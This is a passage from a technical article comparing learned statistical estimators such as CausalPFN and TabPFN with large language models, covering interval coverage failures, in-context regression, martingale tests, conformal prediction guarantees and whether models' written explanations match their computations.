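In the Indomethacin scenario, CausalPFN's intervals contained the truth less often as the sample grew, because they shrank while the average error stayed at about 3 points. With 1,000 patients, the interval extended 3.25 points on either side of an estimate that was off by 3.1 points on average, so it contained the truth only about half the time. The intervals were also too narrow for the random variation in the estimates. Even after the experimenters removed the average error, the intervals contained the truth only 84% of the time in this scenario and 69–74% of the time in the Rotterdam scenario. A user would not see either problem in the output, because the interval still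 narrows as the sample grows.

These failures may partly reflect CausalPFN's training data, in which Melnychuk and colleagues found that confounding was usually weak. In this simulation, confounding is about as large as the treatment effect. The simulation does not test this explanation, and its two scenarios are too few to establish how often such failures occur, particularly since real studies often have continuous variables.

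### Why TabPFN worked in one procedure and not in another

With 200 patients in the Indomethacin scenario, g-computation with TabPFN missed the true effect by 4.3 points on average, and weighting with the same network missed it by 0.4. The network can make small errors in either procedure, but those errors affect the estimate differently.

In an invented example, two groups of patients are equally large. In group A, 30% receive a treatment, which raises the risk of a complication from 20% to 26%. In group B, 70% receive it, and it raises the risk from 5% to 11%. The true effect is 6 percentage points, but when the groups are pooled, the risk is 15.5% for both treated and untreated patients.

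Suppose a predictor underestimates the treatment effect because each predicted risk is off by 1.5 points, giving 21.5% and 24.5% in group A and 6.5% and 9.5% in group B. Its average squared error, the loss it was trained on, rises by only about 0.2%. But g-computation subtracts one prediction from the other, so it returns an effect of 3 points, half the true effect.

If the predictor makes errors of the same size when it predicts treatment, giving probabilities of 31.5% and 68.5% instead of 30% and 70%, weighting returns 5.5 points. Weighting uses the observed outcomes without smoothing them, and the predicted probabilities only determine how much each patient counts.

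Using separate models for treated and untreated patients prevents a predictor from neglecting the treatment, because treatment is not an input to either model. For TabPFN, this lowered the average error with 1,000 patients from 2.6 to 1.2 points in the Indomethacin scenario and from 3.6 to 1.1 in the Rotterdam scenario. The remaining bias must have another source, such as smoothing over the confounders.

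Weighting is not always safer, because it becomes unstable when some patients have treatment probabilities near 0 or 1. In the Rotterdam scenario, where 23% of patients received chemotherapy, TabPFN's intervals had only 91–93% coverage with weighting. Unlike TabPFN, logistic regression was reliable in g-computation there, but its coverage in weighting fell to 75.1% with 1,000 patients. The logistic model had no interactions between variables, and this omission evidently mattered more for predicting treatment than for estimating the effect from predicted outcomes. Coverage therefore has to be tested for the whole procedure, because neither the network's accuracy nor its success in another procedure determines it.

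TabPFN was also slow in this role because of the bootstrap. It took between 13 minutes and 4.6 hours for one dataset on a desktop processor, while CausalPFN took at most 10 seconds.

### Predicting reliability from TabPFN's internal geometry

A warning computed from the network's activations would be useful because it requires neither a simulator nor the true answer. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, looked for one in the 12 layers of TabPFN v2. At each layer, they linked every query row's activation vector to its four nearest neighbours, then tracked how the resulting groups formed, split and merged across layers. They used the number of groups as a measure of fragmentation.

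The tests used artificial classification tasks whose points lay on shapes such as circles, spheres and knots. The true probability of each label was known, so the tests could measure how far TabPFN's confidence was from the truth. On distorted circles with 5,000 query points, the rank correlation between fragmentation and this error was 0.92 over 45 runs. The average error rose from 0.02 on the three easiest of the nine difficulty levels to 0.24 on the three hardest.

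That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters made the tasks progressively harder, and both fragmentation and error rose at each step. Any quantity that tracks the noise in the inputs might have correlated with error equally well. Across all six shapes, with 300 query points each, the correlation was only 0.51. The count also depends on the number of points. It went from about 480 to 740 in the smaller tests and from 9,000 to over 23,000 in the larger ones, so a threshold chosen for one sample size would not suit another.

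For one shape, the trefoil knot, fragmentation tended to fall rather than rise as the knots became harder and TabPFN made more wrong predictions. Hu and Ghelichi suggest that the network's representation collapses when the knot is too tangled to resolve. A monitor that flagged only highly fragmented datasets would therefore have missed many of the knots on which TabPFN did worst.

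## How the failures and missing guarantees compare with those of large language models

Peyrard and Cho warn that their estimators, like large language models, "could exhibit unexpected failure cases and lack strict guarantees of validity". They don't develop the comparison beyond that sentence. A large language model is a network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions.

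Learned estimators and large language models reach their answers in similar ways. Both use fixed weights to infer from a context, by a procedure that nobody wrote down, and both return an answer to almost any input. Both can therefore be wrong on unfamiliar input without warning, as the mutual-information networks were. They differ much more in what people can specify and check.

| | Learned estimator | General language model |
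|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | A simulation program | Text whose composition developers rarely disclose |
| Target | A function fixed by the task distribution and the loss | The next token in the first stage of training; no comparable definition for most uses |
| Form of output | A number, an interval or a distribution | Text, which may contain a number |
| Correct answers for testing | As many as the simulator can generate | Easy to generate for some tasks, such as arithmetic; for many others, people have to supply them |
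| Range of use | One class of statistical problems | Almost anything that people can write down |
| Signs of error | Usually none in the output | Sometimes a claim or a step that a reader can check |

### What the developers specify

Developers almost never disclose the composition and preparation of a language model's training data, even when they release its weights, according to Su (2025) in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* The training datasets of TabPFN v2, a learned estimator, are also proprietary. But anyone who needs an estimator with a known task distribution can write a simulator and train the estimator on its output.

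In the first stage of its training, a language model has a target rule, which is the true distribution of the next token given the preceding text. This is the target for the same reason that the posterior is the target under log loss. The rule describes how documents continue, which may differ from the correct answer to a question. If 60% of the documents containing a certain question go on to give the same wrong answer, a perfect predictor gives that answer a probability of 60%. Later training favours responses that people rate highly, which is closer to what users want but still doesn't define the correct answer. A learned estimator's target rule, by contrast, does answer the user's question, provided that the task distribution suits the data.

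Finding the cause of a failure is also easier with a small network. Peyrard and Cho trained their Set Transformer for mutual information in less than an hour on one graphics processor. If someone suspects that the standard-deviation network fails on log-normal data because it wasn't trained on any, they can add such data to the simulator, retrain the network and compare the results. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that training a leading language model takes tens of thousands of graphics processors, and that developers can afford to do it only once. Researchers instead run the experiment on a much smaller model, which may respond differently to the same change, or compare existing models, which differ in many ways at once because newer ones tend to have both newer designs and training data better suited to the benchmarks.

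### Language models as regressors

Some of these differences disappear when a language model is used as an estimator. The experimenter writes pairs of inputs and outcomes into the prompt and asks for the outcome of a new input. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 language models this way, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In one test, the prompt contained 50 examples with three inputs each. The outcome was a linear function of one input and did not depend on the other two. Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression, 2.26 for GPT-4, 2.58 for gradient boosting and 5.32 for a random forest.

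Coming close to linear regression is more impressive than beating random forests and gradient boosting. Those two methods build their predictions from constant pieces, which fit a sloping line badly with only 50 examples. All the language models did better than simple rules such as predicting the average, but they struggled when the outcomes came from a randomly initialized neural network.

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues repeated the exercise on newer models, mainly Qwen-3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). They drew functions from Gaussian processes and put up to 49 noisy examples in the prompt. The models' errors approached those of Gaussian process regression as the number of examples grew, and were well below those of a rule that copies the outcome of the nearest example.

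Copying the nearest example is a weak baseline in this setting. The paper gives the functions and the noise the same variance, 0.001, so always answering zero has an average absolute error of 0.036. The copying rule can't do better than that even with unlimited examples, because it copies the noise of its neighbour. Knowing the function perfectly would only reduce the error to 0.025. The models' performance also approaches that of Gaussian process regression, which is better evidence that they learn from the examples than beating the copying rule.

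Akata and colleagues also tried to infer the models' prior by calculating how probable their answers are under different kernels. Kernels for rough functions seemed to fit best. But the same analysis also seemed to favour rough kernels when they applied it to a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel, because rough kernels spread their predictions more widely. Correcting for this removed the preference for roughness in some cases, though functions that vary over short distances still fitted the answers better. A learned estimator trained on Gaussian processes would not need this indirect analysis, because the simulator specifies the prior.

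*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares five language models with TabPFN on 20 scientific datasets, from geotechnical engineering to biomedicine. The language models are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the median R² on held-out cases, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average outcome.

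| Examples | Language models, given variable names | TabPFN, XGBoost and random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.346 | −0.081 |
| 50 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| 100 | 0.865 | 0.846 |

Results were similar on six datasets released after all five models' training data ended, so memorization of the datasets can't explain the whole advantage. Most of the advantage came from the variable names. Removing them lowered the language models' median R² by 0.343 with five examples and by 0.04 with a hundred. Without the names, the language models did about as well as the conventional methods with five or ten examples, but worse than TabPFN with 25 or more.

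Column names helped much more when they were attached to the right columns. With five examples, correct names improved R² by 0.343, but the same names attached to the wrong columns improved it by only 0.046. Names from an unrelated field lowered it by 0.063. The language models can therefore use information in column names that TabPFN is not trained to use, but they are less accurate than TabPFN on numbers alone once there are enough examples.

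The form of the output may contribute to this weakness. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026), a paper on predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones, notes a known limitation of language models as regressors, which is that neither the tokens nor the usual training loss directly encodes the distance between numbers. If the correct answer is 200, the loss depends only on the probability of the tokens for 200. A model that puts the rest of its probability on 199 is charged the same as one that puts it on 900, whereas squared error would separate them. (A PFN's log loss also looks only at the density of the true value, so the contrast is sharpest with estimators trained on squared error.)

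All three regression studies scored single predictions. They don't establish whether intervals from a language model would have the coverage it states.

### Do the predictions hold together?

The martingale property requires that simulated observations leave a prediction unchanged on average. It is a useful test for language models because it can be checked without knowing their prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) motivates the test with a clinical trial in which 50 of 100 outcomes are known. An analyst could have a language model generate the other 50 many times and count how often the treatment does better. If the predicted recovery rate drifts as the model generates patients, the conclusion changes even though no new patient has been observed.

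Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models on coin flips. Each prompt contained 50 flips, with the probability of heads set at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the model generated more. Over 25 further flips, most models drifted no more than a Bayesian reference model would by chance, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, such excess drift was more frequent. When the data were draws from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed this test. They conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

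The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than the others, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues note this and therefore concentrate on short sequences. The property also applies only to a system that treats the order of the observations as irrelevant. Order matters in most text, so a language model may continue a list of flips as a sequence with a trend. That would explain a failure but wouldn't help the analyst, since the order of patients in the trial carries no information. Many learned estimators have architectures that rule out such order effects.

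In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) revisited the test with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on multiple-choice questions. They had a model answer the same question repeatedly in one context that included its earlier answers. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of answers with a few drawn independently reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

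The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and TinyMMLU, a small general-knowledge test. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct.

| Method | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, TinyMMLU | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78.0% | 0.107 | 61.2% | 0.246 |
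| Repeated answers | 50.0% | 0.127 | 46.0% | 0.176 |
| Repeated answers after five independent ones | 78.0% | 0.197 | 61.2% | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, after five independent ones | 77.0% | 0.067 | 62.2% | 0.157 |

Settling down doesn't ensure accuracy, because the plain repeated answers were much less accurate than a direct answer. The five independent answers failed to improve calibration on at least one of the two tests. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't ensure calibration. For example, a model that picks one answer at random according to its initial probabilities and then repeats it forever satisfies the property exactly, however bad those probabilities are.

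Their experiment also gives the model no data to learn from, only a question and its own answers, so it doesn't replicate the 2024 tests on newer models. Recent work on coin flips comes closer. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that language models often start from poorly calibrated priors but update them in broadly the right way. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 flips one at a time and compared the probability they assigned to "heads" with the exact answer under a uniform prior. After 75 heads in 100 flips, that answer is 76/102, or 0.745. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1.

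The second finding may reflect the prompt's wording rather than a misjudgment of the coin. The prompt asked the model to predict the next flip, and the best single guess for a coin that favours heads is always heads, so a model could put nearly all its probability on the word "heads" even if it had judged the coin correctly. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a PFN trained on log loss, because its output is a predictive distribution by design.

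### The pull of learned priors

In the workshop example, the prior pulls every estimate towards zero, which lowers the average error because the gauge is noisy. Language models show a similar pull on tasks without noise. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rows of identical letters to count. The model was often right when the answer was a multiple of ten, and always wrong for most other lengths. It was also better at decoding ciphers and forming acronyms when the answer was a common word.

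They explain such errors as Bayesian inference with a strong prior over text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a row of 23 letters has a likelihood of 1 under the answer 23 and 0 under every other answer. An exact Bayesian would therefore answer 23 under any prior that gave 23 some probability. The explanation works if the network's internal count is unreliable, because the count then leaves some uncertainty and the prior can affect the answer.

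Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt greatly improved the results on some of these tasks. Fine-tuning single layers worked more consistently, even though the fine-tuning data contained none of the test answers. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the network already contained the information needed for the right answer. Neither remedy has a close counterpart for a learned estimator, whose user would have to change the simulator and retrain.

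Ma and colleagues measured how language models weigh their priors against examples. They built 25 tasks from physical formulas in which two inputs were equal in every example. For example, kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. If mass and speed are both 2, the energy is 4, and such examples can't show which input is squared. For a new case with inputs of 1 and 3, the answer is 4.5 if the first input is the mass and 1.5 if it is the speed. Only the inputs' names indicate which is which, and swapping the names reversed the models' predictions. As Ma and colleagues added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards the examples. In four of the five models, the shift was consistent with Bayesian updating.

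These results suggest that recent language models can combine prior knowledge with data sensibly on well-chosen tasks, but the prior remains unspecified. Users of TabPFN or a neural posterior estimator can at least ask which task distribution its designers chose. Users of a language model have to infer the prior that the words "mass" and "speed" trigger from the model's answers, one task at a time.

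### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction, the method used to correct a learned estimator's intervals, can also turn a language model's answers into sets with a guaranteed coverage. For multiple-choice questions, a simple version works as follows:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers that are typical of future use.
2. For each, calculate a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the correct answer.
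3. Find the 90th smallest score, for example 0.92.
4. For a new question, report every option with a probability of at least 0.08.

If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first three. The set has at least a 90% probability of containing the correct answer if the new question is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every order of the 100 questions was equally likely. This holds even if the model's own probabilities are poor.

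The guarantee holds on average over questions. If a model puts 0.97 on a wrong option and 0.01 on each of the others, the set contains only the wrong option, and up to a tenth of sets may omit the correct one. For free text, someone also has to decide what counts as a correct answer and how to score answers, and the guarantee holds only under those choices.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) separates a model's confidence, as measured by its token probabilities or the agreement between its answers, from the validity of a procedure. A procedure is valid if its stated coverage holds under the conditions in which people use it. Exchangeability is hard to defend under those conditions because users change their prompts in response to earlier answers, retrieved documents change, and developers update the model.

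A change in the mix of questions alone can break the guarantee. Suppose the sets cover the correct answer for 98% of easy questions and 82% of hard ones, and the calibration questions are half easy and half hard. Average coverage is then 90%. If nine in ten later questions are hard, it falls to 83.6%.

Repeated use causes a different problem, because someone may reword a question until the set contains a single answer. If each of five rewordings had an independent 10% chance of failure, at least one of the five sets would omit the correct answer 41% of the time, and choosing the smallest set tends to favour sets that omit it. Errors also cluster when answers depend on the same material. One misread document can spoil every answer in a conversation, so a 10% failure rate may mean that a few users get almost nothing but failures.

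Xie doesn't think this is a reason to give up conformal methods. Some newer versions adjust to changes over time or allow for dependent data. Xie also proposes monitoring a score, such as how often users correct the answers, and raising an alarm when it moves away from its earlier level. The operator would then suspend the old guarantee and recalibrate. The article is a discussion without experiments, so it doesn't show how much coverage deployed systems lose.

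Learned estimators have some of the same problems. If an analyst runs a network on several versions of a dataset and reports the narrowest interval, that interval also loses its stated coverage. But the simulator produces calibration datasets that are independent by construction, the weights don't change between calibration and use, and a new calibration set needs no human labelling. The main remaining risk is that the real data differ from the simulations.

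Test inversion, which protects coverage at each fixed parameter, has no obvious counterpart for most questions people ask a language model. For example, a question about the year of a treaty has one true answer, but no process repeatedly generates new data from that answer.

### Stated reasons and the actual computation

Language models can explain their answers in words, which no learned estimator in this field does. But the same network generates the explanation, which might not describe how the network reached the answer. Vacareanu and colleagues found that the explanations models gave for their regression predictions sometimes disagreed with the predicted values.

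Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3 to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet, and to write out the steps. It correctly converted the letters to i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then gave the answer as "infield" instead of "infidel". The written steps were right, but they didn't determine the final answer. One example from a model with 8 billion parameters doesn't show how often this happens in larger and more recent systems.

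A plausible explanation also doesn't establish that the reasoning improved the answer. In Ma and colleagues' study, the models' written reasoning drew on domain-specific knowledge when the prompt contained variable names, but turning on extended reasoning didn't substantially improve accuracy. Swapping the names reversed the predictions, which is better evidence that the names mattered than the written reasoning is. An experimenter can run this test on any network, whether or not it produces explanations.

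*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the martingale property to language models' reasoning. If a model reports a probability before and after it reasons about a question, the starting probability shouldn't predict the direction of the change. If claims that start at 70% end at 80% on average, the reasoning tends to reinforce the initial opinion, a pattern the paper calls belief entrenchment. Computing the score doesn't require correct answers, so it can detect this kind of bad reasoning even when nobody can check the conclusions.

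Researchers use the same probes and patches to study how learned estimators and language models compute their answers, but they have clearer quantities to look for in an estimator. They can calculate Σxᵢyᵢ exactly for any dataset, for example, but concepts such as honesty or sentiment have no exact labels, as Joshi and colleagues point out. They add that testing whether a network represents sentiment separately from topic requires examples in which one changes and the other doesn't.

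An experimenter can easily construct numerical examples that change one quantity without changing another. For inputs of 1 and 2, the outcomes (3, 1) and (1, 3) both add up to 4, but Σxᵢyᵢ is 5 in the first case and 7 in the second. Rewriting a film review to change only its sentiment is much harder, because the words that express approval also convey other information.

Peyrard and Cho consider their estimators a promising testbed for interpretability for related reasons. The input is numerical and needs no tokenizing, and the whole computation takes a single pass. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, feeding each token back in, so an explanation may have to cover hundreds of passes. Exact definitions of statistical quantities make hypotheses easier to test, but a network may use none of the quantities on a statistician's list. The partial results on TabPFN show how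 much can remain unexplained.

### Errors that a user can notice

If a learned estimator returns 4.7 when the correct value is 2.3, the user sees only a number of the right kind. A language model's text answer often contains claims that a reader can check separately. For example, a reader can check whether a cited article exists, or see that the decoded letters don't spell "infield". An explanation can therefore reveal an error even if it doesn't describe the model's computation.

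This advantage depends on the task. Vacareanu and colleagues told the models to output only the number, because some added explanations first. A language model used this way gives its user no more to check than an estimator does. Longer answers take time to check, and checking works only where reliable sources exist.

The user of an estimator has to check it with an external simulator or likelihood. When one is available, a program can repeat the check on thousands of datasets, whereas a reader usually has to verify a language model's answer claim by claim.
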